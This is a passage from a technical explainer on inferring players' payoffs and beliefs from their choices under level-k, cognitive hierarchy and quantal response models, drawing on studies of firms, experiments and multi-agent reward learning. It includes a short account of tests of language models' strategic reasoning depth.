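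Let D_L be how much more T is worth than B if Column picks L, and D_R how much more it is worth if Column picks R. In the example game these are θ and −2. The log-odds of T are then

λ[D_R + q(D_L − D_R)].

Subtracting the log-odds in one version of the game from those in another removes the first term. Dividing one such difference by another removes λ and the payoffs as well. With three versions of the game,

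(log-odds₁ − log-odds₂)/(log-odds₁ − log-odds₃) = (q₁ − q₂)/(q₁ − q₃).

The left side comes from observed choices, so the analyst learns the ratio of the change in belief between versions 1 and 2 to the change between versions 1 and 3. *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* (Aguirregabiria, 2019) derives the same ratio for firms, with a rival's costs in place of the column player's payoffs.

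If beliefs are accurate, the ratio should also equal the same ratio calculated from how often Column players actually picked L. This gives a test of accuracy, but the test can miss inaccurate beliefs. Let version 1 be the original game, version 2 a new one in which Column gets 3 for L and 2 for R, and version 3 the swapped game. The ratio is then 0.20 for a level-2 player in either quantal level-k or the cognitive hierarchy, and it is also 0.20 for the actual frequencies when a third of Column players choose at random. The three sets of probabilities differ only by shifting and stretching, which does not change the ratio.

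The same ambiguity means that the swapped game can separate the two kinds of level-2 player only because the analyst knows one of Row's payoffs. A cognitive hierarchy player with D_L = 2.28 and D_R = −2 makes exactly the same choices as a quantal level-k player with D_L = 1.27 and D_R = −0.99, whatever Column's payoffs are, so the analyst could not tell them apart if both D_L and D_R were unknown. The first player cares more about the outcome but is less sure what Column will do. In the example game the analyst knows that D_R is −2, which rules out the second player.

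The analyst needs two more restrictions to determine beliefs and payoffs completely in a game with two players and two actions, such as two known payoffs or two versions of the game in which beliefs are known to be accurate. A theory of levels can also supply these restrictions. Aguirregabiria and colleagues point out that in a level-k model the analyst is free to choose only the lowest type's beliefs, and the payoffs determine the rest.

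Aguirregabiria and Xie applied their method to Goeree and Holt's matching pennies games and found that players correctly predicted how others would respond to changes in payoffs. In Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels's coordination game, players overestimated the chance of coordinating when it was difficult and underestimated it when it was easy. A cognitive hierarchy would produce beliefs that stay too close to the middle in this way, because its players expect some of the others to choose at random. General caution about a new situation could have the same effect.

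### Burger King and McDonald's

In *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) extend this approach to games with many steps. They prove that an exclusion restriction is enough to test whether beliefs are accurate. An analyst who also has reliable estimates of beliefs at two values of the excluded variable can recover the whole belief function and useful information about payoffs.

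They apply their method to store openings by McDonald's and Burger King in the United Kingdom. McDonald's was less likely to open a store where Burger King already had some, but Burger King hardly reacted to the number of McDonald's stores. Either competition did not hurt Burger King much, which corresponds to a low θ, or Burger King was bad at predicting where McDonald's would expand, which corresponds to an inaccurate q.

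The excluded variable is the rival's store network in the previous year. A firm's own network affects the cost of opening more stores, but the rival's old network affects a firm's profit only through what the rival does now. Aguirregabiria and Magesan get the two known beliefs by assuming that firms predict accurately in areas close to the rival's existing stores. They leave beliefs about more distant areas unrestricted. They found that Burger King's beliefs were biased. Assuming accurate beliefs would have made competition look considerably less harmful than it was.

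The result depends on the assumption about nearby areas, which nobody can check with the same data. That assumption is more plausible than assuming accuracy everywhere, but it plays the same role as the known payoff of 2 in the example game.

### When caring about others breaks the restriction

An exclusion restriction fails if players care directly about the variable that is supposed to affect only their beliefs. In the swapped game, this would happen if Row cared about Column's payoff.

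Simple altruism does not change Row's choice here. Suppose that Row adds half of Column's payoff to her own. Column's payoff depends only on whether Column plays L or R, so this adds the same amount to Row's payoff from T as from B.

A level-0 Row player who follows the fairness rule can react to Column's payoffs in the same direction as a level-2 player, without ever thinking about what Column will do. The rule picks the outcome where the two payoffs are closest. With θ = 3, that outcome is T and L in the original game, where both players get 3. After the swap, T and L gives Row 3 and Column 1, while two outcomes involving B have a gap of only 1, so the player switches to B. With the invented linear4 weights used earlier, level-0 Row players pick T with probability 0.67 in the original game and 0.44 in the swapped one.

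An analyst who assumes uniform level-0 play would mistake this reaction for strategic reasoning. The ElementaryNet results, in which even level-0 choices depended on the other player's payoffs, suggest that the problem is common. One remedy is to change Column's payoffs without changing which outcome is fairest.

### What no choices of this kind reveal

Some features of the payoffs cannot be inferred from one-shot choices at any level above 0. One is their scale, unless λ is known. In both quantal level-k and quantal cognitive hierarchy, doubling every payoff of both players and halving λ leaves all choice probabilities unchanged.

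A single known payoff can identify the scale λ if it varies. For a level-1 Row player, raising Row's payoff from (B, R) from 2 to 3 reduces the log-odds of T by λ/2, so λ can be calculated from the size of the reduction. At higher levels, a change in Row's payoffs may also affect what Row expects of Column. To avoid this, Aguirregabiria and Xie suggest a bonus that a player receives for picking one action, whatever the other player does, and that only the recipient knows about. They use it to learn the shape of the noise distribution without assuming a formula for it. In a logit model, a private bonus of one unit for picking T raises the log-odds of T by λ whatever Row's level, because Column does not know about the bonus and cannot react to it.

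Known payoffs for the other player can also help identify precision. In the three versions of the game above, the ratio of 0.20 for level-2 players holds only if λ = 1. It would be 0.24 at λ = 0.5 and 0.10 at λ = 2, because a noisier Column player responds more evenly to changes in payoffs. The ratio reveals the precision that Row attributes to Column, which is Row's own precision only if the model sets the two equal. The quantal level-k estimates give reason to doubt that they are equal, since level-2 players seemed to expect far too much noise.

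Choices also don't identify any part of a player's payoff that depends only on what the other player does. If we add 10 to both of Row's payoffs when Column picks L, Row gets θ + 10 from T and 10 from B. The difference is still θ, so Row behaves as before. Players who predict Row's behaviour therefore make the same predictions as before, and the same holds at every higher level. In the example game, the analyst infers the difference between the payoffs of T and B when Column picks L, which gives the payoff of T only because B's payoff is known to be 0.

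This can hide an important feature of a game, which is whether both players gain from mutual cooperation. Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Both are better off if both cooperate than if neither does. If cooperating raised the other player's payoff by only 0.1, mutual cooperation would make both worse off. The log-odds of cooperating are −λ at every level above 0 in both games, so no amount of data on one-shot choices could tell an analyst which game people were playing.

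Payoff-based level-0 rules change this, because most of them compare payoffs that the logit formula does not. If θ = 1, maxmax selects B in the original game. After the analyst adds 10 to both of Row's payoffs for L, the highest payoff is 11 for T and 10 for B, so maxmax selects T. Under maxmin, T and B were tied, and now B is selected. The actions selected by the fairness and welfare rules can also change, but those selected by minimax regret cannot, since regret depends only on differences between Row's payoffs from each action for a given choice by Column.

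With such rules, level-0 choices carry information about the hidden part of the payoffs, but that information is only as reliable as the rule. An analyst who is wrong about how level-0 players choose would draw confident conclusions about that part, and the other players' choices could not correct them because they carry no information about it. The scale of payoffs usually stays hidden, because doubling both players' payoffs does not change which action is best under any of the all-or-nothing rules.

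### What each level's choices say about payoffs

A level-1 player's choices contain no information about the opponent's payoffs. In the example game with θ = 3, a level-1 Row player picks T with probability 0.62 whether Column's payoff from L is 3 or 300.

Level-2 choices do contain this information. Suppose the analyst knows θ = 3 and λ = 1 but not Column's payoffs, and sees that level-2 players in quantal level-k pick T 92% of the time. The log-odds of T are 2.40, so q must be 0.88, and a level-1 Column player picks L that often only if L pays 2 more than R on average. The analyst can therefore learn something about what Row believes Column's payoffs to be without observing any of Column's choices.

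Even then, a level-2 Row player's choices reveal only averages of Column's payoffs. Suppose that L gave Column 6 if Row picked T and 0 if Row picked B, while R still gave 1. L would still give Column 2 more than R on average, so level-2 Row players would behave the same way. Level-3 Row players would pick T with probability 0.94 instead of 0.92, because they expect Column to anticipate T.

Choices provide similarly limited information about a player's own payoffs. A level-1 player with uniform beliefs chooses the same way whether T's payoffs are 4 against L and 0 against R, or 2 against both. Changing Column's payoffs would not help distinguish these cases, because the level-1 player's beliefs would stay uniform. An analyst can therefore estimate T's average payoff, but not how T's payoff depends on Column's action.

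The general requirement is a rank condition on beliefs. For each version of the game, write down the probabilities that the player gives to the opponent's actions as one row of a table. If λ is known, the player's choices determine every payoff difference between two of the player's own actions if and only if the table has as many linearly independent rows as the opponent has actions. (Rows are linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others.) For level 2 of quantal level-k, the original and swapped games give the rows

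(0.88, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.88),

which is enough for an opponent with two actions. For a level-1 player, both rows are (0.50, 0.50), and adding more versions only repeats them.

The estimate can be imprecise even when the condition holds. To find how much T's advantage depends on Column's choice, the analyst divides the change in log-odds by the change in belief. The belief changes by 0.76 in quantal level-k but only 0.40 in the cognitive hierarchy, so the same sampling error in the log-odds makes the error in the estimate about 1.9 times as large in the cognitive hierarchy. Matching the precision of quantal level-k would take about 3.6 times as many choices.

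### Level-0 players and careless ones

Uniform errors look exactly like level-0 play in data on single choices. Suppose that everyone above level 0 means to pick T but picks B by mistake with probability ε. If s is the share of level-0 players, the overall frequency of T is

s/2 + (1 − s)(1 − ε).

This equals 73% if there are no level-0 players and ε is 0.27, or if 54% of players are at level 0 and nobody makes mistakes. A range of combinations in between also gives 73%.

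This is why Wright and Leyton-Brown could estimate the level-0 share only imprecisely in the level-k model with uniform errors (a median of 18%, with an interval from 1% to 42%), but much more precisely in quantal level-k. Logit errors become rarer as the payoff lost by making them grows, whereas level-0 players choose at random whatever the payoffs. Games with large payoff differences therefore distinguish logit errors from level-0 play.

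That solution depends on knowing the payoffs. When θ is unknown, the analyst cannot tell whether the stakes are large. In the example game with λ = 1, 73% choosing T implies a θ of 4 if everyone is at level 1. If a third of players are at level 0 and the rest are at level 1, θ is about 5.4. If 54% are at level 0, θ would have to be infinite. The analyst therefore has to estimate the level-0 share from other data, such as games with known payoffs or several choices by the same people. Repeated choices help because a level-0 player picks at random every time, while a careless level-1 player picks the best action most of the time.

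### Games where two levels choose alike

Data from the example game cannot identify the shares of higher levels either. In quantal level-k, Row players at levels 2, 3 and 4 all pick T with probability 0.92 when θ = 3, because Column players at every level above 0 behave identically. Swapping Column's payoffs does not help, and the analyst would need a game in which Column's best choice depends on what Row does.

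Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, formalize this requirement. A game distinguishes levels up to some maximum if each of those levels has a different best action. They show that a negotiation game from earlier work on language models cannot distinguish level 2 from level 0. In the game, two players each claim part of a pool of items, and get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims some bundle, the level-1 player claims everything else, and the level-2 player claims the level-0 bundle again.

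In their own game, five players sit in a ring and each requests 1 to 20 points. A player gets 10 extra points for requesting exactly 3 less than the neighbour on the left, and 3 extra for requesting exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the right. Starting from a level-0 request of 20, the best requests at levels 1 to 9 are 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, and level 10 returns to 20. In any game with finitely many actions, the sequence of best actions must eventually repeat, so choices can distinguish levels only up to some maximum.

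The condition suits players who make no mistakes. In the ring game, a level-3 player's best choice is to ask for 11, which earns 21 points with the bonus, but asking for 20, the level-0 choice, earns 20. A logit player with a precision of 0.2 per point therefore picks 11 only 1.2 times as often as 20. Levels 1 and 2 in the example game share the same best action, T, but an analyst who knows θ can still tell them apart by how often they pick it. To tell noisy players' levels apart, an analyst needs the levels to have clearly different choice probabilities, and an analyst who is also inferring payoffs needs this to hold for every plausible value of θ.

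Zhang and Sarkar used their games to test four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. The models generally reasoned to the right depth when they were told how their opponents reasoned. They did much worse when they had to infer an opponent's level from 30 past choices generated with logit noise. When they made mistakes, they had usually computed each best response correctly but taken the wrong number of reasoning steps. So inferring another player's level can be difficult even when every payoff is known.

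### Asking players what they expect

If a player reports their belief about the opponent's move, we can infer their payoffs without knowing their level. For example, if a Row player picks T 73% of the time and says that L has a 70% chance, the formula θ = 3/q − 2 with q = 0.7 gives a θ of about 2.3, without a theory of how the player arrived at 70%.

Reported beliefs can also show that no level fits a player. In Gill and Rosokha's experiment, each student chose among ten strategies in each of 25 repeated prisoner's dilemma games. Students also reported their beliefs about others' strategies in the first and last games, and were paid for accuracy. A student who always defects because she is confused or imitating someone else might report beliefs that match neither level 1 nor level 2. Students who scored higher on a test of logical reasoning were more likely to be classified as level 2, which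 is some evidence that the classification reflects how students reason and doesn't merely fit the data.

Aguirregabiria and Xie cite experiments in which people's reported beliefs differed substantially from those implied by their choices, and one in which asking for beliefs beforehand changed how people played. The inferred payoff is sensitive to errors in reported beliefs. If the player who said 70% was acting on a belief of 60%, θ is 3 instead of 2.3.

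### When the model of behaviour is also unknown

So far the analyst has known what kind of model generated the data, even if not the players' levels. Kashaev and Salcedo (2014), in *Discerning Solution Concepts*, show what can happen when the analyst does not know the kind of model. In their example, two firms decide whether to enter a market, and each earns η more if it enters alone than if both enter. Each firm's costs vary from market to market. The firms know both firms' costs, but the analyst does not.

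One model assumes a Nash equilibrium in which the more profitable firm enters whenever there is room for only one. The other assumes that firms are cautious, so each stays out if it would profit only as the sole entrant and cannot be sure that the other firm will stay out. The cautious model with a larger η predicts exactly the same frequencies of markets with no firms, one firm and two firms as the Nash model with a smaller η.

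The two models can predict opposite effects of the same policy. Suppose a government wants fewer unserved markets and offers Firm 1 a subsidy for entering where Firm 2 does not. The subsidy always reduces the number of unserved markets under Nash equilibrium, but can increase it under the cautious model. Without the subsidy, there are some markets where Firm 1 would certainly have stayed out and Firm 2 would have entered. With it, Firm 2 can no longer be sure of being alone in those markets, so neither firm enters.

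Kashaev and Salcedo prove that an analyst can tell such models apart if each firm has a characteristic that affects only its own profit and can take any value, however extreme. One example is the logarithm of the distance from the market to the firm's existing network. Real data rarely include such extremes. For their main result, they also assume that every player best responds to some reasonable belief about the others. Level-0 players do not, so the result does not directly cover models with levels.

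### Rewards in games with many steps

Markov games add new ways for different rewards to produce the same behaviour. Suppose each state s is given any number h(s), and the reward at every step is increased by h(s) minus γ times the expected h of the next state. The additions cancel along any trajectory except for h at the starting state, which the player can no longer affect, so a driver behaves the same under the old and new rewards.

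The discount factor γ is also unknown. Aguirregabiria and colleagues explain that, without restrictions on the rewards, any value of γ between 0 and 1 can fit the data equally well. Researchers usually assume a value. A variable that affects future rewards but not current ones can narrow the range of plausible values, since a player who ignores it is probably not looking ahead.

Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, calculate how much variation an analyst needs to recover rewards when γ is known. They distinguish changes in how actions affect the next state, such as a wet road instead of a dry one, from changes in the other players' policies. Neither can replace the other. If rewards can depend in any way on the state and on everyone's actions, the analyst needs at least two sets of rules for how the state changes. The number of different opponent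 policies must be at least

(MK − 1)/(M − 1), rounded up.

M is the number of states, and K is the number of separate quantities needed to describe how rewards depend on the opponents' actions. With two states and one opponent who has two actions, K is 2 and the analyst needs three policies. With ten states and three opponents who have two actions each, the analyst needs nine policies if rewards are unrestricted. If the opponents' effects on rewards are additive, five policies are enough, and one set of rules for the state may also be enough.

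With that much variation, the analyst can recover the rewards up to a single constant. This includes the part of the rewards that depends only on what the other player does, which one-shot choices never reveal. A driver who benefits when others yield has a reason to act in ways that lead to situations where they yield, so the benefit affects the driver's present choices.

Liu and Lin assume that players respond to their opponents' actual policies, as in equilibrium. The same count applies to players with levels if we count the policies they expect instead of the actual ones. A level-1 player who always expects uniform play supplies only one policy, however many different opponents the analyst observes. Tian and colleagues avoid most of these requirements by assuming that rewards are a weighted sum of three known features, so their estimates depend on having chosen the right features.

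Meeting the minimum also does not guarantee a useful answer. An opponent who enters a market with probability 0.500, 0.501 or 0.502 supplies three policies that are technically different but nearly the same. Liu and Lin prove that if differences between policies shrink by a factor of ten, the analyst needs about 100 times as much data to measure the effect of a single opponent, and 10,000 times as much to measure an effect that depends on two opponents jointly. Changing the rules for how the state evolves does not reduce these requirements.

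Data on American Airlines and Southwest on 241 US routes illustrate the problem. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the observations, so the data provide little evidence about how American behaves when Southwest is absent. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest's presence on American's payoffs had a confidence interval 52.7 logit units wide, while American's observed behaviour varied over only 8.9. Narrowing the interval to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information.

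## Inverting quantal response equilibrium instead

An analyst can do without levels by assuming that players are in a quantal response equilibrium. Players still choose with logit noise, but each correctly anticipates how often the others pick each action. Row's belief q then equals the share of Column players who pick L, which the analyst can calculate from the observed choices.

Suppose 76% of Column players pick L in the example game and 73% of Row players pick T. With λ = 1, Row's equation becomes 0.76θ − 0.48 = 0.99, so θ is about 1.9. This calculation doesn't require a level-0 rule or a distribution of levels.

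Noti derives the formula for any two-by-two game. With the payoffs of the example game, it is

θ = 2(1 − q)/q + ln[P(T)/P(B)]/(λq).

The term before the plus sign is the Nash estimate, which doesn't depend on how often Row picks T. The term after it is a correction that does. Here the Nash estimate is 0.63 and the correction is 1.31. The correction shrinks as λ grows, so the two methods give nearly the same estimate for very precise players.

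Predicting play from payoffs requires solving for strategies that are responses to one another, and there may be several solutions. Inferring payoffs avoids this step because the solution the players reached can be observed in the data. The coordination version of the example game has three equilibria at λ = 2, but Row's frequencies satisfy the same equation with the same θ in all three. The method fails if the data combine groups that play different equilibria, because the average frequency of L is then not the frequency that any player faced.

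The analyst still has to solve for an equilibrium to predict what people would do if the payoffs changed. Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give a condition on the payoffs that guarantees a single equilibrium for any number of players. Two-player zero-sum games meet this condition, but the coordination game does not. They also calculate how the equilibrium shifts with each payoff, and use this to choose tolls and subsidies that lead players to avoid collisions or share resources fairly.

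### Solving for many payoffs at once

The analyst gets more equations when the players have more actions. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies zero-sum games, in which one table describes both players' payoffs. Comparing each action with a reference action gives m − 1 log-odds equations for a player with m actions and n − 1 for an opponent with n actions. If λ and the frequencies of play are known, these equations are linear in the payoffs.

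The table has mn entries, which is always more than the m + n − 2 equations, so play in a single game cannot determine an unrestricted table. Liao and colleagues therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. The data identify the weights if and only if d of the equations are linearly independent. A game with four actions for one player and six for the other gives eight equations, which can be more than enough for two weights.

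To estimate the weights, the analyst puts the observed frequencies into the equations and finds the weights that minimize the squared discrepancy. The error in the payoffs falls with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as much data. Rare actions are the hardest to handle because a small error in their frequency changes the log-odds a lot. Mistaking a frequency of 2% for 1% changes the log-odds by 0.7, whereas mistaking 50% for 49% changes them by 0.04. If nobody in the sample picks an action, its log-odds are infinite.

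When there are too few independent equations, Liao and colleagues report a set of weights instead of a single estimate. The set contains all weights within a size limit that nearly satisfy the equations. They prove that this set converges to the set of weights consistent with the true equilibrium.

In one of their simulations, the data could not identify all six weights. As the sample grew to a million observations, the estimated payoffs did not converge to the true ones, but the play they predicted did converge to the true play, so checking only the predictions would not have revealed the error.

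The method extends to zero-sum Markov games. At each step, the analyst uses the log-odds to infer the total value of each pair of actions, including future rewards. The analyst then estimates how actions change the state and subtracts the expected value of the next state, leaving the immediate reward. The action frequencies are reliable only if the players reach every state often enough. Liao and colleagues relax this requirement with a version that fits one logit formula to choices across all states, so that data from common states inform the estimates for rare ones.

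In a simulated game with four states and six steps, increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 reduced the average error in predicted play by 66% but the average error in rewards by only 42%. All these results assume that the analyst knows λ and the right features, and that the players are exactly in equilibrium.

### Larger games with many steps

Counting frequencies in every state is impossible when positions and speeds are continuous. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced the method that made reward learning based on noisy choice possible in such games. The method uses neural networks and does not require the analyst to know how actions change the state.

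In their equilibrium, each player responds to the others' actual actions, whereas in quantal response equilibrium each responds to the probabilities of those actions. The players can be thought of as taking turns revising their choices, each making a logit response to what the other is currently doing, until the distribution of their choices is stable. In the example game with θ = 3 and λ = 1, Row picks T with probability 0.95 when Column is playing L and 0.12 when Column is playing R. Column plays L 88% of the time, so Row picks T 85% of the time overall, compared with 92% in quantal response equilibrium.

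The joint probability of everyone's actions has no simple formula, so the method approximately maximises a pseudolikelihood, which is the product of the probabilities of each player's action given the others' observed actions. This removes beliefs from the calculation, but it assumes that players react to moves they could not have seen if everyone moved at once.

The method trains one network to imitate the players and another to distinguish the imitation from real play. The second network contains a reward function, which the analyst keeps after training. In a simulated game where one agent tried to reach a target and another tried to stop it, the learned rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones. An earlier imitation method reached 0.45, partly because its training signal fades as the imitation improves. The players in these tests were programs trained on the true rewards,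 so the results do not show how well the method works on people.

### Estimating precision as well

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* takes λ as known, but Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate it together with the payoffs. Here too, choices depend only on λ times the payoffs. To separate the two, they assume that the square root of the sum of the squared payoff weights equals a known constant, which they set to 1.

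The estimation then takes two steps:

1. Solve the linear equations by least squares to get λ times each weight.
2. Divide all of these numbers by their overall size, which is the estimate of λ.

For example, if step 1 gives 0.3 and 0.4, the estimate of λ is their Euclidean norm, 0.5, and dividing by it gives weights of 0.6 and 0.8. Virk and colleagues prove that the solution is unique if and only if the equations determine every weight and the players do not all choose uniformly at random.

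In their simulations, the true λ was 0.5 and each estimate used 10,000 observations. Their method had an average error of 0.12 in the weights, compared with 0.14 for a method given the true λ. Assuming λ was 1 gave an error of 0.50, and assuming it was 0.25 gave 1.04. The errors from assuming the wrong λ are almost entirely errors of scale. Doubling the assumed λ halves the estimated weights, and since the true weights have an overall size of 1, that alone produces an error of 0.5.

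The new method's good result depends on having the true size as an input. If the assumed size is five times too large, so are the estimated weights. The ratios between the weights are still correct, so we can tell when a player cares twice as much about one feature as another.

Assuming that one payoff is known is often easier to justify than assuming that the overall size of the payoffs is known, and it can also separate λ from θ if the opponent's behaviour varies. Suppose that swapping Column's payoffs reduces the share of L from 76% to 24% and the share of T from 73% to 26%. Because the payoff of 2 for B and R is known, the analyst has two equations, one for each version of the game, in the unknowns λ and λθ. Solving them gives a λ of about 1 and a θ of about 1.9.

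### What noisy followers reveal

Beliefs are even easier to determine when one player announces a strategy. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* considers a leader who commits to a mixed strategy and a follower who observes it and makes a logit response. The leader wants to learn the follower's payoffs.

In one of the paper's examples, the follower gets 0.9 from one action and 1 from another, whatever the leader does. A perfectly rational follower never picks the worse action, so the leader can infer only that the action's payoff is below 1. A noisy follower with λ = 8 picks the worse action 31% of the time, but would pick it only 2% of the time if the payoff were 0.5 instead of 0.9. The leader can therefore estimate the payoff from how often the follower picks that action.

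The leader needs this information because the follower's mistakes can greatly reduce the leader's payoff. In the example, one of the leader's actions has a payoff of 100 if the follower makes a mistake and 0.9 otherwise. Another has payoffs of −99 and 1.1 in the same two cases. The second action is better against a perfectly rational follower, but against a follower who errs 31% of the time, its average payoff is about −30, compared with about 32 for the first.

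If a leader with m actions could see the follower's exact choice probabilities, it could learn all the payoff differences that affect the follower's choices by trying m well-chosen strategies. This number does not depend on how many actions the follower has, because each extra follower action adds m unknowns but also m equations, one for each strategy.

When the leader sees only individual choices, it needs a number of observations roughly proportional to m and inversely proportional to the probability of the follower's rarest action. If followers are perfectly rational, existing methods may need exponentially many observations in the size of the game in the worst case.

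Choices are most informative about payoffs at a moderate level of noise. The information that one choice provides about the difference between two payoffs is λ²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better action. For a difference of 1, this is highest when λ is about 2.4. It falls to zero at λ = 0, where payoffs do not affect choices, and to about a hundredth of its peak at λ = 10, where the follower almost never picks the worse action.

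The paper's simulations show both problems. Estimates improved slowly when λ was low, and very precise followers required a modified method. In that method, whenever a follower gave nearly the same response every time, the leader switched to a more mixed strategy that made the follower's options closer in value.

These results need a leader who can experiment, a follower who knows the leader's strategy, and a known λ. The experiments used only computer-generated games and followers.

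### A test on people with known payoffs

Noti tested inversion on human choices by hiding known payoffs one at a time and estimating them from play. The choices came from an experiment by Selten and Chmura, in which four people played as Row and four as Column in each session. Every game had a single equilibrium, in which both players mix their actions. Noti averaged the choices within each session before estimating the payoffs.

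Besides Nash and quantal response equilibrium, she compared four other accounts of what players do:

- *Action-sampling equilibrium*: players remember 12 of their opponents' past actions and best respond to them.
- *Payoff-sampling equilibrium*: players remember six payoffs from each of their own actions and pick the action with the higher total.
- *Impulse-balance equilibrium*: after each round, players feel drawn towards the other action if it would have paid more, with losses counting double. In equilibrium, the pulls in the two directions are equal.
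- *Quantal regret*: players are more likely to behave in ways that leave them with little regret, meaning that no single action, played in every round, would have earned them much more.

The table shows the errors in the estimated payoffs, which in truth ranged from 0 to 22.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Average error | Within 3 points of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81% |
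| Action-sampling equilibrium | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85% |
| Payoff-sampling equilibrium | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85% |
| Impulse-balance equilibrium | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 2.82 | 2.25 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 2.99 | 69% |

Quantal response equilibrium did significantly better than Nash, but it had the highest root mean squared error of the five methods other than Nash. Most of its estimates were close, but a minority were far off. One possible reason is that the formula divides by q. If Column picks L only 10% of the time, an error of 0.2 in Row's log-odds becomes an error of about 2 in the payoff.

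Most of the differences between the behavioural methods were small. Quantal regret significantly outperformed only impulse-balance equilibrium. Both sampling methods also significantly outperformed impulse-balance equilibrium, but not quantal response equilibrium.

Selten and Chmura had found that the four behavioural equilibrium models predicted play about equally well, with no significant differences after corrections to their calculations. Noti suggests that the choice of model may matter more for estimating payoffs than for predicting play. If so, equal predictive accuracy is a poor reason to treat two models as interchangeable for inference.

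The test favoured quantal response equilibrium in two ways. The model's precision of 1.05 was the value that best fitted the same experiment with all payoffs known. An analyst who didn't know the payoffs could not have calculated it. The sample sizes of 12 and 6 came from the same source. Quantal regret's parameter came from a rule of thumb, and choosing it from the other 11 games instead did not change the ranking.

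Players also had 200 rounds to learn how often their opponents picked each action. Someone playing a game for the first time has no such experience, so the assumption that beliefs match observed frequencies is much less plausible for them.

Noti limited all estimates to the true range of 0 to 22. Widening the range to as much as 40 increased the errors of every method and made impulse-balance equilibrium worse than Nash. Even the better methods were therefore accurate partly because they were given a rough range for the payoffs.

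### How much depends on the logit formula

A good fit is weak evidence for quantal response equilibrium unless the analyst restricts the errors. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008) prove that, with the right error distribution, the model can reproduce any pattern of play in any normal-form game, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. This holds even if the analyst requires the errors for different actions to be independent, or requires them to have the same distribution, but not if the analyst requires both, as the logit model does.

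Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give an example of a person choosing between payoffs of 1 and 2. The error added to the worse payoff is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, while the better payoff has no error. The average error is zero, but the person picks the worse option 90% of the time.

The problem is more serious when payoffs are unknown. If the analyst can choose the error distribution freely, every value of θ fits the data perfectly, so the data provide no information about θ. If the analyst fixes the error distribution instead, some set of average payoffs reproduces any given choice probabilities exactly, a result by Berry that Haile and colleagues cite. In the example game with λ = 1, any frequencies of T and L yield a value of θ, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the players were in equilibrium. To test the model,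 the analyst needs more equations than unknowns, for instance from several games that share the same θ.

Goeree and colleagues respond by keeping the errors general but requiring choice probabilities to meet four conditions. Every action must have a positive probability, the probabilities must change smoothly with payoffs, an action must become more likely when its payoff rises, and actions with higher payoffs must be more likely than those with lower payoffs.

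The last condition alone gives a lower bound on θ. More than half of Row players pick T, so T's expected payoff must exceed B's. With q = 0.76, θ must therefore be greater than 0.63, the Nash estimate. Getting the estimate of 1.9 also requires the logit formula and the value of λ.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* and *Blind Inverse Game Theory* also assume that both players share one λ, which is doubtful. Haile and colleagues note that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber could not fit their data on asymmetric two-by-two games with a single λ, and that they proposed giving each player a separate one.

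### What carries over to players with levels

Much of this algebra also applies to quantal level-k and quantal cognitive hierarchy. The argument here follows from the models' formulas and is not a published theorem. Once we fix what a level-k player expects the opponent to do, the player's choice is an ordinary logit choice:

ln[πₖ(a)/πₖ(b)] = λ·[u(a, s) − u(b, s)], where s is the strategy that the player expects.

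For given λ and s, this is linear in the player's payoffs, as in quantal response equilibrium. But here s has to come from the model, because we can't estimate it by counting the opponents' choices. Those choices still help to estimate the opponents' payoffs and levels.

If level 0 plays uniformly, the equations stay linear at level 1, and also at level 2 if the analyst knows the opponent's payoffs. But in a zero-sum game with unknown payoffs, the same unknown weights determine both a level-2 player's payoffs and beliefs, so the least-squares method of Liao and colleagues does not work without changes.

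Hidden levels create a separate problem because the log-odds of a mixed population are not the average of each level's log-odds. If half of Row players pick T with probability 0.62 and half with probability 0.92, their log-odds are 0.50 and 2.40, which average 1.45, but the log-odds of the pooled frequency are only 1.21. The same problem arises in the heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium of Rogers and colleagues, where players differ in precision but have correct beliefs. The analyst can still infer their beliefs from the observed frequencies, but cannot treat the pooled log-odds as a single player's.

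The beliefs that quantal response equilibrium attributes to players are most accurate for high-level players in a cognitive hierarchy. In the earlier calculations with θ = 3, Row players at level 4 and above expected L to be played about 75% of the time, close to the actual frequency of 76%. Level-1 players expected only 50%, and they outnumbered players at level 4 and above by more than ten to one.

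The results for announced strategies carry over most directly. If Row plays against a computer that picks L with a stated probability, and Row believes it, Row's level does not matter unless it is zero. An experimenter could therefore estimate both θ and λ by using two different stated probabilities, without a theory of beliefs. The same people could then play against humans, and the experimenter could infer their beliefs from their choices if their precision stays the same. For example, if θ turned out to be 4 and λ to be 1, a Row player who picked T 73% of the time against humans would be acting on a belief that L has a 50% chance, as a level-1 player does.

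## How a wrong behaviour model distorts the recovered rewards

An analyst who is wrong about how players reason, how precisely they choose or what they care about can still fit the observed choices perfectly, because the estimate of θ shifts to compensate for the mistake. This shift is easy to calculate when the true payoff is known. In the calculations below, the true θ is 3, and λ is 1 unless stated otherwise.

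### Wrong depth

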